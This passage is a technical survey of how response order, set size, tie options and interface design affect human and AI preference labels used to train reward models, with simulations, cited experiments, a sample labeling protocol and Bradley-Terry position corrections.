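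When Wu reversed every label among the closest 30 percent of pairs, it nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the clearest 30 percent left it largely intact. This matters because order changes more verdicts when responses are close. But the test probably overstates the harm from order effects, because reversed labels teach a model the opposite of what people prefer. With randomized positions, even an extreme bias toward one position would only make those labels random.

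### Learning from rankings of several responses

A developer with rankings can fit a reward model to whole rankings or split them into pairs first, as Ouyang and colleagues did. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that both methods approach the true reward function as the number of rankings grows, provided the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. Splitting works because, under that model, the probability of ranking A above B is the Bradley-Terry probability regardless of the other options in the set. Fitting whole rankings is more precise when there are enough of them, because it accounts for the dependence between pairs from the same ranking.

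For the splitting method, the guaranteed limit on the error is roughly proportional to

√((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features that determine a response's score, n is the number of rankings and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Since n counts rankings, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses do not count as 36 separate observations. Halving the limit takes four times as many rankings. The limit for whole rankings also grows with the square of the number of responses, but Zhu and colleagues think this is because the proof is loose.

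They also show that choosing the response with the highest estimated score can fail no matter how much data there is. In an example with four possible responses, this rule loses at least 0.1 points on average, because a response that labelers rarely compared can get a high score by luck. Lowering the scores of rarely compared responses solves the problem. What a reward model learns therefore depends partly on which responses the developer showed labelers.

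Human rankings break several assumptions behind these proofs. Plackett-Luce requires IIA, equal care at every rank and no influence of position, and it does not account for the careless rankings that Atsusaka and Kim found. The proofs also assume that all labelers share one reward function, that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that sets are small. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to use no more than seven options, while InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine. If Plackett-Luce is wrong, fitting whole rankings may only give a more precise estimate of the wrong values, so splitting them can be safer.

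Splitting a ranking into pairs repeats each response, so a response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, this repetition made the reward model overfit in a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt in one update, which also reduced computation because the model read each response only once.

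They also divided each prompt's total error by its number of pairs. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), prompts with more responses would otherwise have more influence. A ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four. Dividing the error also limits the harm from a careless ranking, but it can't correct the ranking itself.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward model had learned the tastes of particular people by dividing their labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The model predicted 72.4 percent of choices by labelers it had trained on and 69.6 percent of choices by the others. The small gap suggests that the model didn't depend much on individual tastes, but the test can't detect effects of the interface, because all the labelers used the same one.

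### More responses or more prompts?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran simulations to study how best to spend a fixed annotation budget on testing reward models, rather than training them. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the true standard for judging the other nine. They then measured how well a reward model's accuracy on a test set predicted the quality of a chatbot optimized with it.

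Accuracy predicted quality slightly better with five responses per prompt than with two. The correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 when the reward model picked the best of several responses, and from 0.642 to 0.671 when it guided reinforcement learning. These figures do not control for the number of paired comparisons. When Wen and colleagues fixed that number, extra responses still helped with picking the best response, though the benefit soon faded, and made little difference for reinforcement learning.

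The simulated annotators sorted responses by comparing them in pairs, with errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model. They never saw the whole set at once, so a larger set could not tire them or change their preferences. The simulation's estimate of the value of additional responses therefore assumes that labelers judge every pair equally well, which is the assumption most in doubt.

### How near-duplicates can reverse a preference

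*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how training on choices from larger sets can favor what most people dislike. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one kind of answer and 40 percent prefer another. A set contains two nearly identical answers of the popular kind and one of the other. People who like the popular kind split evenly between its two versions, so the three answers receive 30, 30 and 40 percent of first choices.

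A model that assumes IIA derives its scores from these shares. It scores the less popular kind of answer higher by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29 points, and a chatbot trained to maximize the score will produce that kind of answer. With only one answer of each kind, the shares are 60 and 40 percent, and the popular kind scores 0.41 points higher.

The popular kind loses because it supplies 67 percent of the answers but receives only 60 percent of the choices. Xu and colleagues prove a general version for sets of K responses drawn at random from one chatbot. If a share z of the chatbot's responses are of the first kind, training favors the second kind whenever the share of people who prefer the first is below

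(z − z^K) / (1 − z^K − (1 − z)^K)

This is the average share of first-kind responses in sets that contain both kinds. The table gives the threshold for a chatbot that produces the first kind 80 percent of the time.

| Responses in the set | Support the first kind needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 9 | 77% |

The more often a chatbot already gives the popular answer, the higher this threshold is for sets of three or more.

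Xu and colleagues also trained a small reward model, based on Google's PaLM 2, on answers to one question: whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 stood in for human annotators and chose longer, more informative answers written by GPT-4 over short ones from GPT-3.5 about 70 percent of the time. The reward model predicted about 70 percent of test choices when the options were one answer of each kind, but less than 50 percent when they were three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5. The design made this drop likely, because GPT-4 wrote 75 percent of the answers but they received only 70 percent of the choices. By the same reasoning, the reward model would have ranked the two kinds correctly if GPT-4's answers had received 80 percent.

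The problem applies to labels that record only the best of several responses, such as those of Ziegler and colleagues. A full ranking split into pairs avoids it in this example. However, Xu and colleagues show that some training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, scores each response by the probability that the chatbot will write it. If there are 10 ways to phrase the popular answer and 100 ways to phrase the other, the trained chatbot gives the popular answer only 13 percent of the time. Long answers can be phrased in more ways, so this method could favor them.

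### Adding a third option to a dataset of pairs

A third option can reverse a result even if labelers see only two at a time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) simulates five people with preferences among red, green and blue. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green, so blue beats red by three to two.

If the dataset compares every pair of colors equally often, red wins seven comparisons, two against blue and five against green. Blue wins six and green wins two. A Bradley-Terry model gives red the highest score because red always beats green, even though most people prefer blue to red.

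Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 comparisons they generated from these preferences. After standard RLHF, the model almost always answered "blue" when the data contained only red and blue, and "red" when it also contained green. The model chose blue in both cases when trained with a method that aims for the answer most likely to win a majority vote against any alternative.

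The reversal comes from combining different people's preferences into one score. It is not a context effect in the labelers, because nobody's preference between red and blue changed. The example is unusually stark because it uses three one-word answers, but it shows that randomizing what appears on the screen can't solve every problem with choice sets, since the mix of comparisons in the dataset also matters.

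### Training an image generator with different ways of asking a judge

In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare images made from a text prompt. They asked the judges the same question in many layouts and trained a separate model on the answers from each layout.

The researchers first showed five judges the three images that people had ranked highest for each of 300 prompts, plus a fourth, worse image. An image counted as worse only if the judge had rated it at least a point below the top two when shown each image alone, and had chosen both of them over it in paired comparisons. The researchers tried up to fifty such images, one at a time, and counted the sets in which the winner depended on which one they added. To control for noise, they repeated the test with fifty nearly identical copies of one worse image.

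The winner chosen by the judge Qwen3-VL-8B changed in 40.1 percent of sets with different worse images and 9.0 percent of sets with copies. Across the five judges, the rate was 22 to 31 percentage points higher with different worse images than with copies. The worse image itself almost never won, so nearly all the changes were between better images. But this measure counts a set if any of fifty images changes the winner. A single worse image changed the winner about as often as a copy or a plain grey square did, so the study doesn't show that a typical bad image has a special effect on the judge.

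Shuffling eight images shown together in one message changed Qwen3-VL-8B's top choice in 62.5 percent of groups. Averaging its answers over eight orders reduced that rate to 25 percent.

Chang and colleagues propose showing the judge each pair in both orders and adding up its confidence, a method they call Swap-Pair. Suppose one image deserves a lead of 0.4 points and the judge gives whichever image comes first a 0.5-point bonus. The better image leads by 0.9 when it comes first and trails by 0.1 when it comes second. Counting votes gives a tie, but adding the two results puts the better image ahead by 0.8. Such ties are common, since the judge's two answers disagreed for 45 percent of pairs of leading images.

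The researchers then used Qwen3-VL-8B's judgments to train an image generator. At each step the generator made eight images per prompt, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. The table shows how often a separate preference model scored the trained generator's image above the original generator's. It also shows how often human raters preferred images from the generator trained with Swap-Pair to those from each alternative, counting ties as half.

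| How the judge saw the images | Wins over the original generator | Raters favoring Swap-Pair |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 56.2% | Not tested |
| All eight together | 55.0% | 58.6% |
| All eight, averaged over eight orders | 62.1% | 55.9% |
| In pairs, one order | 62.6% | 54.6% |
| In pairs, both orders, counting votes | 63.2% | 53.1% |
| In pairs, both orders, adding confidence (Swap-Pair) | 66.4% | |

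Averaging over orders improved results by 7.1 points when eight images were judged together, though part of that gain may come from reducing random error. For pairs, asking in both orders and counting votes added only 0.6 points. Adding up confidence instead of counting votes added another 3.2 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for keeping the strength of a preference than for swapping the order alone. Adding up confidence also did better in the human ratings, but its advantage over counting votes was small enough to be chance.

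When images were judged in only one order, position bias also added noise to the rewards. The image shown first won 62.5 percent of the time, and the software always showed earlier images in the group first. The first image in each group therefore received an average reward of 0.625, while the last received only 0.376. An image's place in the group was unrelated to its content, so the generator could not learn to exploit the bias, and it still improved.

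Swap-Pair needs 56 judgments to compare eight images, while the alternative shows all eight together and needs only one. The extra judgments nearly doubled the time per training step, but Swap-Pair still performed better when the researchers gave the alternative more computing time.

### Judges of text and larger sets

Order also affects AI judges that compare text, but the size and direction of the effect vary widely. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in several languages and found that they chose whichever response came first in both orders in 15.0 percent of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2 percent. Their verdicts stayed the same after a swap in only 64.8 percent of cases. By contrast, judges that ranked five responses in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) favored the response in each position between 17.9 and 22.4 percent of the time, close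 to the 20 percent expected without bias.

The layout of the prompt can change which position a judge favors. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* placed a news article either before or after two summaries and tested the summaries in both orders. Judges usually favored the summary next to the article. When DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the same position in both orders, it chose the first 52 times as often as the second if the article came first. If the article came last, it chose the second 3.6 times as often as the first. Letting judges declare a tie and having them assess each criterion before deciding reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent.

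Researchers disagree about whether judges are less consistent when responses are close. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 judges in *Judging the Judges* and found that position mattered much more when the gap in quality was small. However, they estimated that gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, so inconsistent judging itself made the gap look smaller. The study of summaries found that pairs were nearly as similar when verdicts were consistent as when they were contradictory, but similar texts can differ in quality.

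Order can change which response wins even when a judge's average bias is small. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges scored responses against a rubric, and a cosmetic change of order altered which response scored highest for about a quarter of prompts. Even the judge with the least overall bias changed its top choice for 21 to 38 percent of prompts. Training a reward model on such scores would teach it a different winner for those prompts, depending on the order used.

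In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) studied much larger sets, with 5 to 160 options and one correct answer. As the number of options grew, accuracy fell and models chose early options more often. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text did not reproduce the pattern, so prompt length can't fully explain it. With 160 options, splitting them into smaller groups or combining answers from several random orders raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Most of the detailed tests used small models, and few labelers would see so many responses.

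### Why these results do not measure human labelers

The simulations show how certain kinds of labels affect trained models, but not how often people produce such labels. Wu chose which labels to flip, GPT-4 made the choices in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues gave their simulated people fixed preferences.

AI judges show order and set effects, but probably for different reasons than people do. They don't get tired, skip the last response to finish sooner, or remember their first answer when they see a pair again in the other order. The effect of adding worse images may not carry over either, since researchers have rarely found the attraction effect when people choose among pictures.

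Repeating the image experiment with human labelers would be impractical, because one training run with Swap-Pair used about 90,000 judgments and the researchers ran it 16 times. A developer could instead randomly assign labelers to judge the same responses in pairs or in sets of four, train a reward model on each group's labels, and test both models on new choices. The test would need to randomize the positions of the options and include more than one set size, because a test in one format would favor the model trained on that format.

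## Labeling interfaces and the evidence for each design

Developers can limit order and set effects through the screen layout, the question they ask and labelers' schedules. Randomizing the order of responses protects a comparison regardless of labelers' habits. Claims about the best question or session length need experimental evidence, and few experiments have used AI responses.

### Random order and the Williams square

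Randomizing positions takes almost no effort and prevents any model or style from regularly getting the favored position. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), for example, annotators compared reports two at a time, and the software randomized both the order of the pairs and the side on which each report appeared. The software should also save each position, because nobody can check for position bias later without that record.

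Random order balances positions only on average. If four labelers each see responses A, B, C and D in their own random order, A has a 32 percent chance of never coming first and only a 9 percent chance of appearing exactly once in each position. Full counterbalancing, which uses every possible order equally often, guarantees that each response appears equally often in every position, but it requires 24 orders for four responses and 362,880 for nine.

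A Latin square puts each response in every position once, so four responses need only four orders. Penn State's course notes page *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, which covers experiments that give each person several treatments, shows two such squares side by side.

| Labeler | Ordinary Latin square | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B C D |
| 2 | B C D A | B D A C |
| 3 | C D A B | C A D B |
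| 4 | D A B C | D C B A |

In the ordinary square, B comes right after A three times, while C and D never do. If A is so good that it makes the next response look worse, only B is affected. In the Williams square, each response comes right after every other response exactly once, so the effect is spread equally across B, C and D. Two of its four orders are the reverse of the other two, so each response comes somewhere before every other response in exactly half of the orders.

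The statistician E. J. Williams described these designs in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (1949). An even number of responses requires the same number of orders, and an odd number requires twice as many, so nine responses need 18 orders. A larger design also balances the effects of responses further back in the order, provided those effects don't interact, and needs 12 orders for four responses. R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs* describes a free function that generates the basic square.

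A balanced Latin square is most useful when its letters stand for four competing models, or when several labelers judge the same four responses. If one labeler judges four samples from a single model, the letters are arbitrary and simple randomization works just as well. The case for balancing which responses appear next to each other comes mostly from other fields, and labelers who see four responses at once may not read them in the intended order. A developer who uses the square should include all four orders in every block of four tasks and assign them at random within the block.

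### How many swapped pairs a lean requires

In a swap test, only contradictory pairs, in which the labeler picks the same position both times, provide evidence of a lean toward one position. D is the share of pairs that are contradictory. L is the lean, measured as before by subtracting the pairs in which the labeler picks the second position both times from those in which the labeler picks the first both times.

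*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for how many judgments a developer needs to detect that a share of votes differs from 50 percent. For a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer needs about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is the share's distance from one half. If a model wins 56 percent of the time, δ is 0.06 and detecting the difference takes about 731 judgments.

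The same rule works for a swap test. Among contradictory pairs, the share that favors the first position differs from one half by L/(2D), so the test needs about 10.5 × D²/L² contradictory pairs. Since only a share D of the repeated pairs are contradictory, the number of pairs to repeat is

n ≈ 10.5 × D / L²

| Contradictory pairs | 5-point lean | 10-point lean | 15-point lean |
|---|---|---|---|
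| 20% | 840 | 210 | 93 |
| 30% | 1,260 | 315 | 140 |
| 40% | 1,680 | 420 | 187 |

These numbers assume that the pairs are independent. If labelers differ in how they lean, a developer needs more pairs, and preferably more people.

A developer who randomizes sides can check for position bias more cheaply by using ordinary labels instead of repeats. With a 10-point lean, the first position wins 55 percent of ordinary labels, and about 1,050 labels are enough to detect this. The main reason to pay for repeats is to measure how often people contradict their own verdicts, which can't be measured from ordinary labels.

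Lee suggests estimating the size of an effect from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments before setting the budget. That is risky when the effect is small. After 50 judgments, an observed share of 56 percent is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 42 to 70 percent, so the pilot can't show whether the full study needs a hundred judgments or many thousands.

### Ratings or choices

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly train on choices and keep ratings as extra information. Labelers who choose between two responses don't have to agree on what a rating of 5 means, but their choices don't record whether either response was good.

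Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected human ratings and pairwise comparisons of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. The ratings scored each response separately from 1 to 7, and the comparisons included an "equal" option. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices, the two formats agreed in only 40.6 percent of 500 comparisons. About 33 percent would have matched by chance, given how often each format produced each answer.

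Most of the mismatches were mild. In 45 percent of comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In 14 percent, the two formats produced opposite winners.

People also disagree within a single format. When Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7 percent, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and choices was 63.1 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the labels may come from different numbers of people, but they give little reason to think that changing the format affects labels more than changing the annotator.

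Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged by choosing between responses, the choice-trained model's picks beat those of a reference model 45.1 percent of the time, compared with 39.2 percent for the ratings-trained model's picks. When people judged by rating, the ratings-trained model led by 0.7 points. The researchers conclude that each evaluation method favors models trained on the same kind of feedback. With 553 test prompts, a 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the results support that conclusion only for evaluation by choice.

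Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared ratings with choices more cleanly by having each person use both formats on the same material at different times. The 33 participants, from a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. Chance-corrected agreement between people on which response was better was 0.38 from ratings and 0.40 from choices, so asking for a choice barely improved agreement.

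Individual annotators gave the same verdict in both formats 60 percent of the time and opposite verdicts 12 percent of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. But they didn't have anyone repeat a format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the difference.

Comparing annotators' preferences with their ratings of individual responses also provides a way to check for position bias without swapping the order. Annotators preferred the first response in 43 percent of cases and the second in 37 percent. But the first responses had also scored higher when annotators rated each response alone, with 23 percent receiving the top score, compared with 16 percent of the second responses. The difference in preferences therefore probably reflects quality, although this comparison is too rough to rule out a small bias toward the first response.

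### The painting study and its first-option win rates

The strongest result in favor of choices over ratings comes from a study of Chinese paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 paintings in three categories, with five specialists per category. Each specialist first rated 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and use of color, then rested for two days and compared 612 pairs of the same paintings. The specialists' rankings agreed more when they were based on choices (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on ratings (0.697).

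The choices took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7. One specialist's choices took about seven hours and produced a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the full panel's. Three specialists' ratings took under an hour and a half in total and correlated 0.91 with the full panel's ratings. The comparison favors the three specialists because they make up more than half of their panel, but it suggests that a developer on a tight budget might do better to hire more raters than to switch to choices. The specialists also already knew the paintings when they compared them, which could have helped them choose.

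Every specialist favored the first painting, labeled A, picking it between 52.8 and 70.0 percent of the time. These rates aren't clear evidence of position bias, because the study's description of its interface and quality checks doesn't mention randomizing which painting was A. If the software built pairs from a list with the better paintings near the top, careful judges would also pick A more often. The differences between specialists aren't clear evidence either, because the three categories used different paintings and some specialists declared far more ties than others.

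Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs for each specialist, and the specialists matched their own earlier answers 78 to 93 percent of the time. Swapping the sides on those repeats would have given strong evidence of whether position affected the answers.

### Best-worst choices and full rankings

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* found that best-worst scaling was more reliable than ratings for short phrases. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) tested the method on AI outputs in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. Crowdworkers judged how faithful four machine-written summaries were to each of 200 news articles, 100 from each of two datasets.

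Like Abdalla and colleagues, the researchers checked reliability by correlating scores from two halves of the judgments, here using each model's average score. On CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries were about equally accurate, the correlation was 0.88 for best-worst choices and 0.46 for ratings from 1 to 5. On XSum, where one model was clearly worse than the rest, it was 0.90 for best-worst choices and 0.93 for ratings. Best-worst choices thus seem to help when responses are close in quality, because many raters using the 1 to 5 scale give them all a 4 or a 5. However, each correlation is based on only four models, and agreement on individual summaries was low with both methods.

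Reliability rose slightly further on both datasets, to 0.92 and 0.93, when workers also rated how far apart the best and worst summaries were on a 3-point scale. This extra rating takes little effort, and it fits with Chang and colleagues' finding that an AI judge's strength of preference is worth keeping.

None of these experiments had people rank nine responses in full, so they don't show whether the lower ranks justify the extra reading.

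### Ties, "neither" and forced choices

Some interfaces force a decision, such as the four-point preference scale with no neutral option used in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026). This guarantees a winner for every pair, but *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) objects that it hides which verdicts were forced. Adding a single "tie" button only partly solves this, because people may press it both when the answers are alike and when they are torn between two very different ones.

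A tie option can reduce the number of labels needed to detect a preference. Suppose 40 percent of labelers see no difference between two responses, and the rest prefer A by 60 to 40. If everyone has to choose and the undecided guess, A wins 56 percent of the time, which takes 731 labels to detect. If the undecided declare a tie, A wins 60 percent of the remaining votes, and about 440 labels are enough, including the ties. This advantage disappears if people with weak but real preferences also press "tie".

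Research from other fields is divided on whether a "no preference" option improves results. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) departed from an international standard for such tests by including the option, because earlier work had found that it tends to give more precise results. In simulations for *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), the option narrowed the margin of error but made real differences look smaller. The simulated observers declared a tie whenever a difference fell below a threshold, and the analysis split each tie evenly between the two sides.

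People differ in how similar two options must be before they call them a tie. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that forced choices gave the best data, followed by choices with a tie option and then graded ratings. Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.25 when the researchers counted ties as votes for one side, but only 0.07 on whether a pair was a tie.

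Ties are common in AI comparisons, and they don't mean that two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 to 40 percent of votes in three datasets from Chatbot Arena were draws. Draws were 37 percent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones, but hardly any more likely between models with similar ratings. Rating systems that ignored draws predicted later votes 0.5 to 3 percent better. This is a reason to be careful about how ties affect a model's score, not a reason to remove the tie button. Reward models can also learn from ties, using training methods such as those in *TODO* (2024) and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024).

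An option to reject both responses records whether either was acceptable, but voters' standard for "acceptable" rose over time on Chatbot Arena. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues took models with many votes, estimated each month's change from pairs that didn't include the model, and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. A developer running a long project can make the same correction by regularly mixing in a fixed set of old pairs.

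### What appears on the screen together

Labelers rely less on memory when they see two responses side by side. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with professional translators. The same three people judged each machine translation in three ways. The table shows their chance-corrected agreement on which of two translations was better.

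| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors in two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose between two side by side | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Translators marked errors much more consistently when they saw both translations together. If two translations from Chinese shared an error, translators who saw them together marked it the same way in each 68 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when they saw them separately. Simply choosing between the translations, the task most like preference labeling, raised agreement very little, though Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than marking errors.

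The passages averaged 32 words in one language pair and 72 in the other, and side-by-side agreement was highest for the shortest ones. Side-by-side display could help more with long answers because they are harder to remember, or it could help less if labelers stop comparing them closely. An interface can also show one response first and then add the second beside it. This controls the reading order without making labelers rely on memory, but nobody seems to have tested it against showing both at once.

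Extra questions divide labelers' attention. *The urban right to AI* (2026) had people compare images on six criteria, and its designers found that showing all six at once was tiring, so they showed three at a time. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), listeners had to submit an overall choice between two synthetic voices before they saw six detailed questions, and they couldn't change it afterwards. This prevents the detailed questions from influencing the overall choice, but a labeler who notices a factual error while answering them can't revise the choice. Neither project reports an experiment testing its design.

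### Sessions and breaks

Designers set session limits mostly by judgment. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues gave crowdworkers blocks of 20 summaries, which took about 20 minutes, and allowed each worker at most two blocks. *The urban right to AI* spread about 750 comparisons per person over each two-week batch. Zhao and colleagues required their specialists to look at each pair for at least 10 seconds, well below their median times of 21 to 28 seconds.

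None of these projects randomly assigned people to different limits, and the survey research on fatigue doesn't establish how many tasks people can do before quality starts to fall. Short sessions are a sensible precaution with long responses, but they are harder to schedule. They may also lower quality if people need time to settle back into the task.

### How strong the evidence is

| Design | What it fixes | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
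|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions, saved with each label | Links between position and model or style | Almost none | Strong, because it works whatever the size of the lean |
| Williams square | Chance imbalances in position and neighbors | Some planning | Strong for balance; untested on whether neighboring AI responses matter |
| Swapped repeats | Reveals leans and contradictions | One extra judgment per pair | Strong as a measurement, and already in use on AI responses |
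| Choices instead of ratings | Different uses of a scale | Many more judgments | Mixed: almost no gain on AI responses, a clear gain on paintings |
| Best-worst of four | Raters who give everything a high score | More reading per task | Moderate: a large gain on one set of AI summaries, none on another |
| Full ranking of nine | Few pairs per prompt | Memory and effort | Weak: no comparison on AI outputs |
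| Tie option | Guesses that look like preferences | Some weak preferences | Mixed, and mostly from other fields |
| Side-by-side display | Reliance on memory | Screen space | Moderate, from short machine translations |
| Overall verdict first | Influence of detailed questions | No second thoughts | Weak: in use but untested |
| Short sessions and breaks | Possible fatigue | Scheduling | Weak: no randomized test on AI labels |

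### A protocol for 200 hours of labeling

Suppose a developer can pay 20 people for 10 hours each to label pairs of 300-word responses. Reading a pair takes two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute, so allowing three minutes per pair leaves 30 seconds to decide and no time to look up facts. A set of four responses takes about six minutes.

| Task | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs | 3,000 | 150 |
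| Repeats with the sides swapped | 320 | 16 |
| Repeats with the same sides | 80 | 4 |
| Pairs that a second person also judges | 200 | 10 |
| Pairs with a known factual error | 80 | 4 |
| Sets of four, marking best and worst | 160 | 16 |

Labelers train before the 200 hours begin, and each then works in ten one-hour sittings on different days. The software assigns sides at random, with each model on the left equally often for each person, and saves the position, time and labeler with every verdict. Labelers say which response is better and whether it is much or slightly better, or declare a tie. After that, they say whether each response is acceptable.

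Repeats appear at least one sitting after the original pair, mixed in with new pairs. If 30 percent of swapped pairs get contradictory labels, 320 repeats are just enough to detect a 10-point lean. The new pairs can reveal an overall lean of about 7 points even if a fifth of them are ties. They are much less useful for measuring individuals, because one person's 150 new pairs would reveal a lean only if it were about 30 points or more. The same-side repeats show roughly how often people change their minds when nothing on the screen has changed.

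Each set of four contains two responses that someone else has already judged as a pair and two others, arranged in the four Williams orders. The developer measures how often judgments from the sets match the earlier verdicts, then compares that rate with how often two people agree on an ordinary pair. With 160 sets, this check would probably detect only a drop in agreement of about 17 percentage points or more, so it can reliably reveal only a large effect of using sets.

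The checks take a quarter of the time, although the second opinions and the sets of four also produce labels for training. If the budget shrinks, the developer should cut the sets of four first and the swapped repeats next, because the developer can still use the new pairs to detect an overall lean toward one position, as long as the software randomizes and saves the positions.

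## Statistical corrections for order, set size and careless answers

A developer can estimate what the labels would have shown without order effects or careless answers if the developer recorded each option's position, repeated some pairs and included questions with known answers. The corrections adjust shares and scores but can't identify which individual labels are wrong. Each correction depends on an assumption about how labelers make errors.

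### A position term for pairs

In 1977 the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added one number to the Bradley-Terry model for the advantage of coming first. If that advantage is g, then

P(A beats B when A comes first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g))

When A comes second, g counts against it, so a − b + g becomes a − b − g. Butler and Whelan (2000) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that the same term can represent home advantage in sport. To fit the model, software finds the scores and the value of g that make the expected number of wins equal the actual number, both for each item and for the first position.

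In this model, the log-odds of a win (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal the score gap plus the position bonus for the option shown first, or minus the bonus for the option shown second. Suppose A's score is 0.5 higher than B's and the position bonus is 1.5. A's log-odds are 2 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, so it wins 88.1 percent of the time in first position and 26.9 percent in second. A developer who knows both rates can convert them back to log-odds and recover the score gap, which is half their sum (0.5), and the position bonus, which is half their difference (1.5).

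A developer who randomizes the order but ignores position will average the two win rates instead.

| Position bonus | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Lead implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.13 | 65.2% | 59.1% | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% | 0.30 |

With a position bonus of 0.13, randomizing the order leaves almost nothing to correct. With a bonus of 1.5, A still comes out ahead after randomization, but its estimated lead is 40 percent smaller. The lead shrinks because win rates flatten out as they approach 100 percent, so the bonus raises A's win rate in the good position by less than it lowers it in the bad one.

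The position term corrects the estimated lead to 0.5 on average, but the bias still makes each label less informative. With a bonus of 1.5, the developer needs about 1.7 times as many labels to estimate the lead as precisely as with no bonus.

### Why positions have to vary

If A always comes first, the labels determine only the sum of A's lead over B (a − b) and the bonus for coming first (g), no matter how many labels are collected. For example, if A wins 70 percent of the time, a log-odds of 0.85, then a lead of 0.85 with no bonus fits perfectly, and so does a bonus of 0.85 with no lead.

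With three chatbots, software may return an estimate of position bias even when the order never varies. Suppose A always comes before B and C, and B always comes before C. The log-odds for the three pairs are a − b + g, b − c + g and a − c + g. Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves g, the position bias. But this works only if score gaps add up exactly, as Bradley-Terry requires. If they don't, perhaps because labelers value different things in different pairs, the software will report the discrepancy as position bias. Randomizing positions makes it possible to estimate the bias without this assumption.

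Most preference datasets show each pair only once, so g must be estimated by comparing different pairs. If the whole gap between 41.6 and 36.5 percent in HelpSteer2-Preference is an order effect, being second adds ln(41.6/36.5), or 0.13, to the log-odds that a response is preferred. On the Elo scale used by many chatbot leaderboards, where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, a model that always appeared second would gain about 23 points. But if stronger models supplied more of the second responses, some or all of the 0.13 reflects quality, and correcting for all of it would underrate those models. If positions were randomized, neither position would have better responses on average, so the developer could treat a gap too large to be chance as an order effect.

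The figure of 0.13 is rough even if order is the only cause. It leaves out tasks with no preference and treats all pairs as evenly matched. If many pairs had a clear winner, a larger bonus would be needed to produce the same gap. But each verdict averages three annotators, which can make a small lean in each look larger.

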